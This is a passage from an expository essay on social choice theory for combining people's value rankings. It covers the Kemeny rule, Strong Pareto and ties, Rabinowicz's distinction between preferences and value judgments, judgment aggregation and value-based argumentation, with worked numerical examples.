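| Dutch survey, loosest limit | 1 | 0.25 |
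| Dutch survey, upper quartile | 3 | 0.12 |
| Dutch survey, median | 8 | 0.08 |
| European study, upper quartile | 1 | 0.33 |
| European study, median | 2 | 0.16 |
| European study, lower quartile | 11 | 0.02 |

The lower quartile split the Dutch residents into 45 groups, including one large group and many with only one person. The researchers preferred the version with eight groups. One of these groups ranked becoming a major energy supplier first among the six policies, and another ranked it last. Of the two European groups, one consisted mostly of Western countries and leaned towards permissiveness. The other consisted mostly of Eastern countries, along with Italy and Portugal, and leaned towards religiosity.

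The researchers also report substantially higher "utility" than the method of Lera-Leri and colleagues achieves with p = 1 or p = ∞. They define utility as minus the squared gap between a person's values and the agreement, with larger penalties on the values the person weights most. Some of the gain comes from the test's design, because their algorithm maximises this quantity while the rival methods minimise something else. Dividing people into groups also almost inevitably reduces the gaps, which would vanish if each of the 876 residents had their own group.

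*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* addresses the second problem with two scores. Representativeness is the average share of a person's stated comparisons that their group's value system reproduces. Conciseness is the smallest disagreement between any two groups' value systems. Splitting a group in two may improve representativeness, but if the new groups want nearly the same things, conciseness falls towards zero.

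Having a separate ordering for each group is useful when decisions can also differ between groups. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could adopt different policies in areas where different groups predominate. They also claim that their limits keep the group's decisions close to those its members would make, but this doesn't follow. The friend in their travel example who gives safety a weight of 0.6 and power 0.2 prefers car sharing by 4.4 to 3.6. If an agreement moved both weights to 0.4, the private car would win by 4.2 to 3.8. And if a shared system needs one set of norms, somebody would still have to choose between the groups' orderings wherever they conflict.

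### Distance and welfare

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 "utilitarian" and p = ∞ "egalitarian", labels from earlier work that linked the first to Jeremy Bentham and the second to John Rawls. On this reading, p = 1 maximises total welfare and p = ∞ protects whoever is worst off. Both claims assume that the distance between a person's ranking and the result measures how badly the result treats that person.

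This assumption often fails. A wheelchair user may rank the values exactly as the majority does, and so be at distance zero from a result that leads the city to build no ramps. The person at the greatest distance could be a wealthy resident who has unusual opinions and is unaffected by the decision. Rawls was concerned with people's shares of things such as income and opportunity, which a ranking of values doesn't record.

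Even if distance did measure a loss of welfare, the labels "utilitarian" and "egalitarian" wouldn't determine the exponent p. A utilitarian adds up losses, so p = 1 if the loss grows in proportion to distance and p = 2 if it grows with the square of the distance, as Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues assume. They maximise the sum of utilities within each group and suggest that the result could count as egalitarian, although maximising a sum of utilities is the usual definition of utilitarianism.

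The labels fit least well when the rankings are judgments. Someone who judges that privacy matters more than safety will think the opposite result is wrong, but may be no worse off. Lederer and colleagues themselves consider majority rule desirable when people are estimating a true ranking and make errors. Distant judgments may still deserve some weight, because the minority could be right or because the system will govern them too, but these are arguments about error and legitimacy. If the concern is that a decision will harm a minority, the survey should include questions about how the decision would affect people, since their value rankings don't contain this information.

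## Checking the result against unanimity

The Kemeny rule satisfies two of the three forms of unanimity defined earlier. If everyone ranks safety above honesty, so does every closest ranking (Weak Pareto). If everyone ties the two, so does every closest ranking (Pareto indifference). If some people rank safety higher and the rest tie the two, a closest ranking never puts honesty above safety, but it may tie them, which violates Strong Pareto.

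The problem arises only when some answers contain ties. If every respondent gives a strict ranking and nobody ranks honesty above safety, then everybody ranks safety above honesty. With strict rankings, therefore, Strong Pareto requires no more than Weak Pareto.

### When everyone ranks safety higher

Suppose everyone ranks safety above honesty, but a proposed result puts honesty above safety. Swapping the two and leaving every other value in place reduces the result's distance from each respondent's ranking on this pair from 2 to 0.

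The swap also affects comparisons with other values, such as privacy. A place above privacy has code 1, a place level with it has code 0, and a place below it has code −1. In the proposed result, the higher of the two swapped places has code x and the lower has code y. A respondent's own ranking gives safety code s and honesty code h. Before the swap, honesty has the higher place, so comparisons with privacy add |x − h| + |y − s| to that respondent's distance. After the swap, they add |x − s| + |y − h|. Since x ≥ y and s ≥ h, the second sum pairs the larger codes with each other and the smaller codes with each other, so it is never larger than the first. The same holds for every other value, so the swap brings the result at least 2 closer to every respondent's ranking.

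The proposed result might instead tie safety and honesty. In that case, move safety just above the level they shared and honesty just below it. Each respondent's distance on the pair falls from 1 to 0. If privacy was on the same level, it now lies between the two, and the effect depends on where the respondent puts it:

| Respondent's place for privacy | Distance on the two privacy pairs, all three tied | Distance on the two privacy pairs, S, P, H |
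|---|---|---|
| Above both | 2 | 2 |
| Tied with safety | 1 | 1 |
| Between them | 2 | 0 |
| Tied with honesty | 1 | 1 |
| Below both | 2 | 2 |

The new ranking is at least 1 closer to every respondent's ranking, so a ranking that ties or reverses the unanimous order can't be the closest. Because each person's distance falls, the proof also works for minimizing the sum of squared distances or the largest distance.

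It doesn't work for every measure of distance. In the earlier example of two equal groups who both ranked honesty above privacy, Cook and Seiford's measure and Duddy and Piggins's measure both made the all-tied ranking one of the closest. Under those measures, a closest ranking can violate even Weak Pareto.

For strict rankings, *Optimal majority rules and quantitative Condorcet properties of setwise Kemeny voting schemes* (2023) uses the same exchange of two items to study a variant of the Kemeny rule that also counts disagreements about which item comes top in sets of three. Under this variant, if the share of voters who rank one item above another exceeds 1 − 1/(n² − 3n + 4), where n is the number of items, every closest ranking puts those two items in the same order. The threshold is 75% for three items and about 93% for five.

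### When everyone ties the two values

Now suppose that all n respondents tie safety and honesty, but a proposed result separates them. Because of the tie, each respondent ranks safety and honesty the same way against every other value, such as privacy. A given place in the result therefore adds the same distance on comparisons with the other values whether safety or honesty occupies it.

Let p and q be the distances that the two places add through comparisons with other values. The pair itself adds n, because the proposed result is 1 away from each of the n respondents on that pair. Moving both values to the place that adds less distance replaces p + q with twice the smaller number, which is no more than p + q, and removes the n. The total falls by at least n, so every closest ranking ties the two values.

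For example, suppose six of ten people tie safety and honesty above privacy, and four tie them below it. If the result is safety, privacy, honesty, then ranking safety above privacy adds 8, ranking honesty below privacy adds 12, and separating safety from honesty adds 10, for a total of 30. Tying both above privacy gives a total of 16.

This proof relies on adding up distances. The place with the smaller total distance can still be the farther one for a particular respondent, so the argument doesn't automatically carry over to squared distances.

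### When some rank safety higher and the rest tie

The ten-person example that introduced the computation shows that Strong Pareto fails. All ten people rank safety at least as high as honesty, and three rank it higher, yet the closest ranking is unique and ties them at the top.

The swap shows why the rule can't go further and reverse the pair. If a result puts honesty above safety, swapping them doesn't increase anyone's distance on comparisons with other values, because the inequality for third values required only s ≥ h, which also holds for people who tie the two. On the pair itself, people who tie safety and honesty stay 1 away, and each person who ranks safety higher comes 2 closer. The reversed ranking therefore wasn't the closest if at least one person ranks safety higher.

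Splitting a tie offers no such guarantee. It adds 1 to the distance of each respondent who ties the pair, plus 2 for each other value that both the respondent and the proposed result tie with the pair. If enough respondents tie the pair, these increases outweigh the reduction in distance for those who rank safety higher.

Chebotarev and Shamis, in *From Incomplete Preferences to Ranking via Optimization*, find the same behaviour in a least-squares method and consider it typical of methods that search for the best ranking with ties allowed. In such a ranking, one item can only be higher than, lower than or equal to another. A small advantage may be closer to a draw than to a win, in which case the method ranks the two items equal. They think even a small advantage should count if someone has to choose a single item, but this leaves open whether it should count in a ranking of values.

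### Two values and any distance

Rabinowicz first observes that no choice of distance avoids the problem. Suppose there are only two values, safety and honesty, and m people rank safety above honesty while the other t people tie them. Let k be the distance between ranking safety above honesty and tying them.

- "Safety above honesty" is 0 away from m people and k away from t people, for a total of tk.
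- The tie is k away from m people and 0 away from t people, for a total of mk.

The distance k between two different rankings is always positive, so it cancels, and the tie is closer exactly when t is larger than m. With three people for safety and seven for a tie, the total distance is 7k for safety and 3k for the tie. The distance from either to "honesty above safety" doesn't matter, because choosing that ranking would also violate Strong Pareto.

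Rabinowicz notes that the result also holds for squared distances, with k² in place of k. If we minimise the largest distance instead, the two rankings are level, because each is k away from somebody, so the tie is still at least among the closest. Rabinowicz therefore considers a more detailed rule, leximin, which minimises the largest distance and then the number of people at that distance. That number is t for "safety above honesty" and m for the tie, so the tie wins again if t is larger than m.

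The proof has two assumptions that someone could reject. One is symmetry: the distance from a tie to a strict order equals the distance from that strict order to the tie. If turning a respondent's tie into a strict order counted as 1 and turning a strict order into a tie counted as 3, the total distance in the example would be 7 for putting safety first and 9 for the tie.

The other assumption is that the result comes from the same set of rankings as the answers. If respondents may tie values but the result may not, the result can't be a tie, and safety comes first. The proof also doesn't cover average positions, because they can fall between the positions that individuals give. In the example, safety's average position is 1.35 and honesty's is 1.65, so safety stays ahead, as it is for the three people who see a difference.

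### The closest ranking as a median

When some people rank honesty higher, the two-value case reduces to finding a median. Each answer can be coded as 1 if it puts safety first, 0 if it ties the values and −1 if it puts honesty first. The Kemeny–Snell distance between two answers is then the absolute difference between their codes, and a median of the codes has the smallest total distance from all the answers.

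Suppose that m people put safety first, t tie the values and b put honesty first. Putting safety first gives a total distance of t + 2b, and a tie gives m + b. Safety first is strictly closer only if m > t + b, meaning more than half of all respondents choose it. If exactly half do, safety first and the tie are equally close. Romano and colleagues state the equivalent condition for a tie, which is the single best choice for a pair taken alone only when fewer than half the respondents support each strict order.

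A median depends on the middle answer, however lopsided the rest are. Two groups of 100 people show the consequence:

| | Safety first | Tie | Honesty first | Total if safety comes first | Total if they tie | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 49 | 51 | 0 | 51 | 49 | Tie |
| Group B | 51 | 0 | 49 | 98 | 100 | Safety first |

The rule doesn't put safety first for group A, even though nobody in that group thinks honesty should come first. It does put safety first for group B, where almost half the people think honesty should come first.

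Squaring the distances replaces the median with the mean, rounded to the nearest of the three codes. If six of ten people choose safety, two rank the values equally and two choose honesty, the median is 1 and safety comes first. The mean is 0.4, so the squared rule returns a tie. When nobody chooses honesty, the mean is the share who choose safety, and both rules put safety first only if more than half choose it.

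### How other values change the threshold

With three or more values, majority support for a tie no longer guarantees one. Rabinowicz gives an example with three respondents:

- One ranks safety first, privacy second and honesty third.
- One puts privacy first and ties safety and honesty below it.
- One ties safety and honesty and puts privacy below them.

Two of the three tie safety and honesty, and nobody ranks honesty higher. The total distances for each pair are as follows.

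| Pair | First above second | Tie | Second above first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and honesty | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Safety and privacy | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Privacy and honesty | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The ranking S, P, H has a total of 6, an average of 2 per respondent. Every ranking that ties safety and honesty has a total of 7, an average of 7/3, wherever it places privacy. One majority puts safety above privacy and another puts privacy above honesty. A ranking that follows both must put safety above honesty, so Strong Pareto holds here even though a majority ties safety and honesty.

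Rabinowicz treats this as a marginal complication, but other values can also work in the opposite direction and produce a tie against a majority. Take seven people:

- Two tie safety and privacy and put honesty below them.
- Two put safety first and tie privacy and honesty below it.
- Three tie all three values.

Four of the seven people rank safety above honesty, and nobody ranks honesty higher. If these were the only two values, safety would come first. But under the pair penalties that Kawashima and Sukegawa use, tying all three values gives a total penalty of 8, while the next best rankings give 10. Separating safety from honesty would reduce the penalty for that pair by 1. Privacy could then no longer tie with both, and separating it from one of them would add 3, because five of the seven people tie privacy with safety and five tie it with honesty.

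The rule can override a majority in this way only up to a certain size. Suppose m people rank safety above honesty, t people tie the two, and nobody ranks honesty higher. Suppose also that the result ties safety and honesty, with k other values on the same level. Now consider changing the result by either raising safety just above that level or lowering honesty just below it.

Either change alters the total on the safety–honesty pair by t − m. For each other value c on the level, raising safety adds the number of respondents minus twice the number who rank safety above c. Lowering honesty adds the number of respondents minus twice the number who rank c above honesty. Anyone who ranks safety above honesty must rank safety above c, or c above honesty, or both, so these two counts add up to at least m. The effects of the two changes therefore add up to at most

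2(t − m) + 2kt = 2[(k + 1)t − m]

If m is greater than (k + 1)t, this sum is negative, so at least one of the changes lowers the total and the tie wasn't closest. With v values in the survey, k is at most v − 2, so a tie is impossible if m is greater than (v − 1)t. This condition holds when more than half of the respondents rank safety higher in a survey of two values, more than two thirds in a survey of three, and more than 80% in a survey of five.

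### Leaving out people who tie everything

Rabinowicz connects Strong Pareto to a condition he calls Indifference. Under this condition, removing the respondents who rank all the items equally must not change the result, as long as somebody remains. The reasoning is that a voter who doesn't mind which option wins can't be disappointed, so ignoring that voter does no harm.

His second observation is that minimising distance also violates this condition, for every distance measure. If three people rank safety above honesty and seven rank the two as tied, "safety above honesty" isn't the closest ranking. Without the seven, it is the closest, because its distance from everyone left is zero and every other ranking's distance is greater. The seven therefore change the result, although under Indifference they should have no influence.

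The same happens in the seven-person example. Without the three people who tie everything, three rankings are equally close, and all of them put safety above honesty. The ten-person example has nobody to remove, because the seven people who tie safety and honesty all rank privacy either above or below the pair.

Indifference alone therefore doesn't imply Strong Pareto. Rabinowicz derives Strong Pareto from it with the help of Weak Pareto, which he calls Unanimity, and the independence of irrelevant alternatives:

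1. Suppose that everyone ranks a at least as high as b, and some people rank a higher.
2. By independence, the order of a and b in the result depends only on how people rank those two, so one can drop all the other items.
3. The people who tied a and b now tie everything on the list. By Indifference, one can remove them.
4. Everyone who remains ranks a above b, so by Unanimity the result does too.

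Dropping items in the second step requires a form of independence that applies across lists of different lengths. An alternative is to keep the full list and change the answers of everyone who tied a and b so that they tie all the items. Nobody's comparison of a and b changes, so ordinary independence is enough.

Rabinowicz doesn't think the derivation is worth much as an argument for Strong Pareto, because independence is so questionable. But it does help to locate the disagreement. The Kemeny rule violates both independence and Indifference, but the failure of independence can't explain the ties when there are only two values, because then there are no irrelevant alternatives. Unanimity holds in that case and Strong Pareto still fails, so the cause can only be the failure of Indifference. The rule violates Indifference because it counts a tie as an answer that the result should match.

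### When respondents skip comparisons

All these proofs assume that every respondent gives a complete ranking. If people skip some comparisons and the researcher leaves the missing pairs out of the count, the protection against reversals disappears. Suppose that five people each compare only two values:

- One ranks safety above honesty.
- Two rank honesty above privacy.
- Two rank privacy above safety.

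The ranking H, P, S disagrees only with the first person, for a total of 2, while every other ranking has a total of at least 4. It puts honesty above safety, although the only person who compared the two ranked safety higher. This doesn't formally violate Weak Pareto, which applies only when everyone ranks safety higher, but a reader who saw a count of one to nothing for safety would hardly expect honesty to come out ahead. Swapping the two values no longer lowers the total, because the people who ranked privacy against one of them didn't rank the other.

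Chebotarev and Shamis study incomplete comparisons of this kind. They propose a condition called self-consistent monotonicity, under which an item must not rank below another if it did at least as well against opponents ranked at least as high in the result. Items with identical records must tie. They show that several extensions of the Kemeny rule violate this condition. For instance, if the only respondent ranks safety above both honesty and privacy but doesn't compare those two, honesty and privacy have identical records and must tie. But the rule treats a tie and either strict order as equally close to the respondent's answers.

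### Propositions with logical links

The combined result is less certain to respect unanimity when people accept or reject statements instead of ranking items. Judgment aggregation studies how to combine such answers when the statements are logically linked, so that accepting some rules out others. The natural distance is the Hamming distance, the number of statements on which two sets of answers differ. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* (Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues, 2015) points out that minimising the total distance from the result to each person's answers gives the Kemeny rule for strict rankings when each statement compares two items and the answers must be transitive.

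Minimising distance sometimes preserves unanimity better than other methods do. In one of Rabinowicz's examples, three people consider three claims and a fourth statement that all three claims are true. The claims might be that a planned bridge is safe, quiet and affordable. Each person accepts a different two of them, so everyone rejects the fourth statement. The "premise-based procedure" settles the claims by majority and deduces the rest. A majority accepts each claim, so the procedure accepts the fourth statement even though everyone rejects it. This result differs from each person's answers on two statements, for a total distance of 6. Adopting any one person's answers gives a total of only 4 and keeps the unanimous rejection.

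In other cases, minimising distance itself overrides a unanimous judgment. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, presents an example with three judges and ten statements in abstract symbols. Here is part of it, with a bridge as the subject:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge will open | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If it opens, tolls or taxes will rise | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
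| Tolls will rise | Yes | No | No | No |
| Taxes will rise | No | Yes | No | No |

The other six statements form two more groups like the last three rows, each with its own "if it opens" statement and two possible consequences. Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's aren't. The majority accepts that the bridge will open and that tolls or taxes will then rise, but rejects both increases. One rule selects the consistent set of answers that agrees with the majority on as many statements as possible. Keeping "the bridge will open" means changing one answer in each of the three groups. Rejecting it means changing only that answer, because in this logic an "if" statement counts as true when its first part is false. The rule therefore gives the result that the bridge won't open, although all three judges say it will.

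The sum of Hamming distances is tied in this example. If the result is that the bridge will open, the smallest possible total is 4 for each of the three groups, or 12. If the result is that it won't open, the total is 3 for contradicting the three judges plus 3 for each group, also 12. Adding a fourth group of the same form raises the totals to 16 and 15, so the closest set of answers denies that the bridge will open, even though every judge accepts that it will.

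Slavkovik distinguishes a strong unanimity principle, which requires every result to contain a unanimous judgment, from a weak one, which requires at least one result to contain it. The draw violates the strong principle, and the version with four groups violates both.

Rankings avoid this problem because swapping two items in a ranking always produces another ranking, while swapping the answers to two linked statements may produce a contradiction. So a survey that collects only complete rankings of values keeps its guarantee of Weak Pareto, but a survey that also includes conditional statements, such as "if a system may lie, it must tell the user afterwards", can lose it.

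### Checking real data

Strong Pareto applies to a pair only if no respondent dissents, which is rare in a large survey. If one person in a hundred would rank honesty above safety, there is about a one-in-a-million chance that nobody does so in a random sample of 1,376, the size of the Dutch energy survey. The condition is more likely to apply in small panels, and in surveys whose design rules out one of the two orders, as the Dutch matrix did for leadership and cooperation.

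A researcher can check a result in six steps:

1. **Count the answers for each pair.** Record how many people rank the first value higher, how many tie the two and how many rank the second higher, and keep missing answers separate, since coding them as ties can produce a tie that nobody asserted.
2. **Mark the pairs without opposition.** These are the pairs in which nobody ranks one of the two values higher. Note whether everyone agrees on a strict order, everyone ties the values, or the answers are a mixture.
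3. **Look up the marked pairs in every closest ranking.** If all the answers are complete rankings, a unanimous order must reappear, a unanimous tie must reappear, and a mixture must produce either a tie or the order that some people gave. Anything else shows that the ranking isn't closest, because of a programming error or because an approximate method such as BOLT stopped too early.
4. **Find the cause of each tie that violates Strong Pareto.** If more people tie the pair than rank it strictly, the direct comparisons already favour a tie. If fewer do, other values on the same level are responsible, as in the seven-person example.
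5. **Measure how close the decision was.** To gauge the gap between two neighbouring items in a result, Chebotarev and Shamis suggest comparing the best total with the totals for rankings that tie or interchange them. For a pair that the result already ties, the corresponding comparison is with the best ranking that separates them. In the integer program described earlier, setting the variable for "honesty at least as high as safety" to 0 forces safety above honesty. In the ten-person example, this raises the total from 11 to 15.
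6. **List the near misses.** A pair with 400 answers for safety, 970 ties and 6 for honesty escapes Strong Pareto on a technicality. The researcher should report its three counts next to the tie, as for the pairs with no opposition at all.

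## Judging whether the violation is acceptable for values and for preferences

A tie that violates Strong Pareto is the ranking closest to the answers, not a calculation error. Rabinowicz thinks a group should reject the tie if its members stated preferences and accept it if they made value judgments. The reasoning comes from the 2011 paper, which he called "a skeleton of an argument", and he repeats the conclusion in the abstract of the 2016 chapter.

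Neither work seems to have received a published reply. The philosophers Teddy Seidenfeld and Gustaf Arrhenius raised two of the most direct objections privately with Rabinowicz, and these appear in footnotes to the 2011 paper.

### The argument in steps

Suppose that ten residents rank two sites for a playground. Three rank the north site higher, seven tie the two sites, and nobody ranks the south site higher. If these rankings express preferences, the argument runs as follows:

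1. The group's ranking guides its choice, so the town will build on the site that the group ranks higher.
2. In choosing, the group should satisfy its members' preferences as far as it can.
3. The north site satisfies three people and frustrates nobody, because the other seven don't mind.
4. The south site frustrates three people and gives nobody anything they wanted more.
5. The group should therefore rank the north site higher.

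Rabinowicz also makes the argument in terms of welfare. If people are better off the more their preferences are satisfied, then moving from the south site to the north site raises the total welfare of the ten people.

Now suppose that the ten are a panel, and that the town has asked them which site would be better for its children. They give the same rankings, but the argument changes:

1. The panel's ranking is its answer to a question on which the members disagree.
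2. Each member's answer deserves equal consideration.
3. "The sites are equally good" is a possible answer, and it contradicts "the north site is better".
4. Seven members give the first of these answers and three give the second.
5. The panel should therefore answer that the sites are equally good.

A resident who doesn't mind which site is chosen loses nothing either way. But a panel member who judges the sites equal believes that "the north site is better" is false, so a panel that adopts this statement rejects that member's answer.

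The contrast is sharpest in a large group. If one person out of 1,376 ranks the north site higher and the rest tie the two sites, Strong Pareto puts the north site first. This is harmless if the other 1,375 don't care where the playground goes, but if they have judged the sites to be equally good, one person's opinion prevails over theirs.

### Whether a group can ignore people who don't mind

Seidenfeld objected to the argument about preferences. A group that prefers a to b should be willing to give something up to get a, but Seidenfeld asked why it should do so if only a few members prefer a and nearly everyone else is indifferent. Rabinowicz answers from the standpoint of a preference utilitarian, who wants to satisfy people's preferences as much as possible in total. On this view, the group still has a reason to make a sacrifice, but a correspondingly small one. If the north site is worth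 €10 to each of three residents and makes no difference to anyone else, the town has a reason to spend up to €30 extra on it, whether it has ten residents or a thousand.

To work out such a sum, the town would have to know how strongly people feel, which rankings don't show. But Strong Pareto never requires a sacrifice that anyone minds. If the north site would cost every resident an extra €1, the seven indifferent residents would rank the south site higher, and Strong Pareto would no longer apply.

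Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that respecting unanimous preferences can conflict with individual liberty. The Institute for New Economic Thinking summarises the result as showing that nobody can apply the Pareto criterion and also let individuals each decide at least one pair of personal alternatives. In an example with the same structure as Sen's, Ana and Ben have one free ticket to a boxing match. Ana finds boxing degrading and would like nobody to go, but she would rather go herself than let Ben enjoy it. Ben would most like Ana to go, but he would rather go himself than waste the ticket.

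- Both prefer Ana going to Ben going, so unanimity ranks "Ana goes" above "Ben goes".
- Ben decides whether Ben goes, which ranks "Ben goes" above "nobody goes".
- Ana decides whether Ana goes, which ranks "nobody goes" above "Ana goes".

The three results form a cycle. Rabinowicz sets such cases aside and points out that they count against Weak Pareto too. The Kemeny rule satisfies Weak Pareto, so accepting its ties would not remove the conflict.

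Ties add one complication. Suppose Ben doesn't mind whether his front door is red or blue, and Ana, who lives opposite, prefers blue. Strong Pareto makes blue the group's preference. This frustrates nobody, but a liberal might doubt that the group should have any preference about Ben's door.

Rabinowicz also sets aside an objection from the philosopher Philippe Mongin, who calls unanimity spurious when people agree only because they hold different beliefs. For example, Ana and Ben might both prefer a tram line to a bus lane. Ana wants more shoppers in the town centre and thinks a tram would bring them, while Ben wants fewer and thinks a tram would keep them away. If they agreed about the tram's effects, one of them would prefer the bus lane, so their agreement gives the town little reason to build the tram line.

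Indifference can also be spurious. The seven residents may tie the two playground sites because they think both are far from the main road. If the north site is beside the road, they will be unhappy when the playground opens there. The claim that the north site frustrates nobody would then be false, even though the survey recorded their answers correctly.

In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Adler (2016) gives a basis for Strong Pareto that avoids both problems. The first premise, from the philosopher John Broome, is that x is morally better than y if everyone is at least as well off with x and some people are better off. The second premise links welfare to preferences, but only those a person would have if they were rational, well informed and self-interested. Adler calls this correction "laundering".

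Good information removes the misunderstandings about the tram and the playground. If Ana and Ben are self-interested, each cares only about their own evening, and Ana has no wishes about how Ben spends his. Ana then wants to stay at home and Ben wants to go, so "Ben goes" is at least as good for both as every other outcome, and the cycle disappears.

A survey records people's preferences without filtering them. The case for applying Strong Pareto to these preferences therefore depends on how well informed the respondents are, and it weakens if their answers express wishes about other people's lives.

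### Whether equal consideration requires a tie

The panel's tie comes from majority votes on two claims, as in the earlier calculation. All ten members accept that the north site is at least as good as the south site, and seven also accept that the south site is at least as good as the north. Under strong Pareto, any single member could instead veto the second claim.

However, averaging the judgments also gives each one equal consideration, without necessarily following the majority. If "north is better" counts as 1 and "equally good" as 0, the panel's average is 0.3. The seven have had their full influence, because without them the average would be 1, but the north site stays slightly ahead.

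Rabinowicz could reply that a ranking cannot express a lead of 0.3. It can only put the north site first or tie the two, and a tie is closer to 0.3. This reply depends on his view that rankings should preferably be combined into another ranking. If the panel could publish scores, it could report a small lead for the north site without dismissing anybody's answer.

The size of the majority also matters. Rabinowicz appeals to a case in which an "overwhelming majority" judges the options equal. But with two options, minimising distance also produces a tie when only 51 of 100 members judge them equal. A tie is much less obviously the right summary of the panel's opinion in that case than when 95 members do.

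### When the group has to choose

Adler finds it plausible that a well-designed voting rule should satisfy Weak or Strong Pareto whether voters are considering their own welfare, morality or something else. If so, a violation would be unacceptable even when people vote on their moral judgments, which conflicts with Rabinowicz's view.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Adler is describing institutions that leave a choice to voters. Arrhenius challenged Rabinowicz on the same point. Suppose the panel must name one best site instead of ranking them all, and everyone thinks the north and south sites are better than all the others. All ten members accept that the north site is among the best, but only seven accept that the south site is. Rabinowicz agrees that the panel should then name the north site.

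The panel can say that the sites are equally good and recommend building on the north one without contradicting itself. None of the seven members has to give up a judgment, since none of them claimed that the south site was better. If the sites are equal, the panel may choose either, and the three members' objection to the south site is a reason to choose the north.

This matters for AI because developers may want an ordering of values mainly to settle conflicts between them. Suppose three of ten people judge safety more important than honesty, and seven judge them equally important. A system then faces a single case in which it must sacrifice one or the other to the same degree. All ten can accept protecting safety, but three would object to protecting honesty. Arrhenius's reasoning therefore favours safety, even if the combined ranking is a tie.

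However, an ordering of values is usually a standing rule, and the seven may not accept "safety always wins" as one. Honesty would lose every conflict of this kind. Someone could accept each decision on its own and still deny that the system treats the values as equally important.

The stakes in a conflict are also rarely equal. Suppose a system is considering a reply that gains 5 units of honesty and loses 4 units of safety. With equal weights, the reply is a net improvement of 1. If safety has a weight of 3 and honesty a weight of 2, the gain is 10 and the loss is 12, so the system rejects the reply. The seven people who judged the values equal would call rejecting it a mistake, so not everybody can accept the higher weight for safety.

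Some people may tie two values because the right order depends on the situation. Lera-Leri and colleagues give the example of someone who values freedom over safety in general but puts safety first during a pandemic. A survey that asks for one order without giving a context might record this person's view as a tie. A strict order would then be wrong for them in some situations, whichever value came first.

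So Arrhenius's point justifies using the minority's view to choose between otherwise evenly balanced options, but not recording safety as more important and then using that order, or weights based on it, in every kind of conflict.

### What a tie does in value-based argumentation

Value-based argumentation uses an ordering of values to decide which objections succeed in a debate. It represents the debate as a network of arguments that attack one another, each based on a value. An attack succeeds unless the argument under attack is based on a higher-ranked value than the attacking argument.

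*Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi, 2019) illustrates the method with a debate about banning diesel cars. The proposal to ban them is based on environmental responsibility. One objection, based on social fairness, is that artisans need protection and can't afford to replace their cars. Social fairness is above environmental responsibility in two of the three experts' rankings and in the panel's combined ranking, so the objection succeeds.

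In the same debate, one argument is that the city can't afford any additional costs, which appeals to economic viability. Another is that health matters more than the economy, so the city should spend whatever it needs to fight pollution, which appeals to environmental responsibility. Suppose these two arguments attack each other. The table shows the result under each possible order of the values.

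| | Environmental responsibility ranks higher | The two values tie | The other value ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artisans objection attacks the ban | The attack fails | The attack succeeds | The attack succeeds |
| Cost and health arguments attack each other | Only the attack on the cost argument succeeds | Both attacks succeed | Only the attack on the health argument succeeds |

When only one of two arguments attacks the other, a tie between their values has the same effect as ranking the attacker's value higher. Suppose that three of ten people rank environmental responsibility above social fairness and seven tie them. The closest ranking is a tie, so the artisans objection succeeds, as it does under the seven people's own rankings. Strong Pareto would rank environmental responsibility first, and the objection would fail. Seven of the ten people would disagree with that outcome,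 so Arrhenius's reasoning does not support Strong Pareto here.

When two arguments attack each other, a tie between the values behind them leaves the debate unsettled. Under a cautious rule, a person would accept neither the cost argument nor the health argument. A more permissive rule would let a person accept either one, but without a reason to choose between them. If three people rank environmental responsibility above economic viability and seven tie them, all ten can accept the health argument under the permissive rule, but only seven can accept the cost argument. This is the situation Arrhenius described, and the three people's view is a good reason to prefer the health argument.

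Lisowski and colleagues require strict rankings from the experts and in the result, and use a separate rule to break ties in the panel's scores. A developer who used a tied result in such a system would also need a tie-breaking rule. Breaking the tie alphabetically would put economic viability above environmental responsibility, although nobody in the example ranks it higher. That is worse than a tie, whether the rankings express values or preferences, because it contradicts all ten people's rankings.

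Lisowski and colleagues also study combining people's views about which attacks succeed, rather than their rankings of values. Under majority rule, the combined network keeps an attack if at least half of the people think it succeeds. In these examples, seven people think the artisans objection succeeds, ten think the attack on the cost argument does, and seven think the attack on the health argument does. The network keeps all three attacks, as it would if the values tied, so majority rule doesn't remove the disagreement with Strong Pareto. Lisowski and colleagues prove that if a method of combining attacks meets several natural requirements, its result may not correspond to any ordering of the values.

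### People and dimensions of value

Strong Pareto also appears in work on how a thing's value along different dimensions combines into its overall value. Hedden and Nebel (2024) apply social choice theory to this question, with dimensions such as cost and safety in place of voters. Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of Value*, defend Strong Pareto in this setting, which says that if A is better than B along one dimension and at least as good along all the others, A is better overall. For example, if the north site is closer to the school and the two sites are equal in every other respect, the north site is better.

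The same need not hold for ten panel members, three of whom favour the north site, because a panel member's tie is a judgement about overall value. A member who ties the sites has already considered cost, distance and everything else, and has concluded that neither site is better. A tie on cost alone means only that cost gives no reason to prefer either site.

Hedden and Muñoz define a dimension as a genuine and distinct respect in which something can be good or bad, and on which its overall value depends. A panel member's opinion doesn't fit this definition, because a site doesn't become better for children when Ana judges it better. A resident's welfare does fit, at least if what is good for residents contributes to what is good overall. Hedden and Muñoz mention that individual welfare levels serve as dimensions in social choice theory. Their definition helps explain Rabinowicz's distinction.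 Strong Pareto is plausible when each person's ranking reflects part of what makes an option better, and much less plausible when the rankings are competing opinions about which option is better overall.

It is also a better basis than the observation that indifferent people have nothing to complain about. Hedden and Muñoz discuss a common defence of Strong Pareto, the No Objection Argument, according to which nothing counts against choosing A if A is better in one way and not worse in any other. Rabinowicz reasons the same way about people whom neither site frustrates. The trouble is that people who can't compare two options also have no objection to either one.

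An example from the philosopher Caspar Hare shows the consequence. Three people face three plans, each giving everyone a career. None of the people can compare a professor's life with a journalist's, even if one of the two is slightly improved, but they all prefer a slightly better professor's life to an ordinary professor's life.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Journalist | Professor, slightly better | Professor |
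| Ben | Professor | Journalist | Professor, slightly better |
| Chloe | Professor, slightly better | Professor | Journalist |

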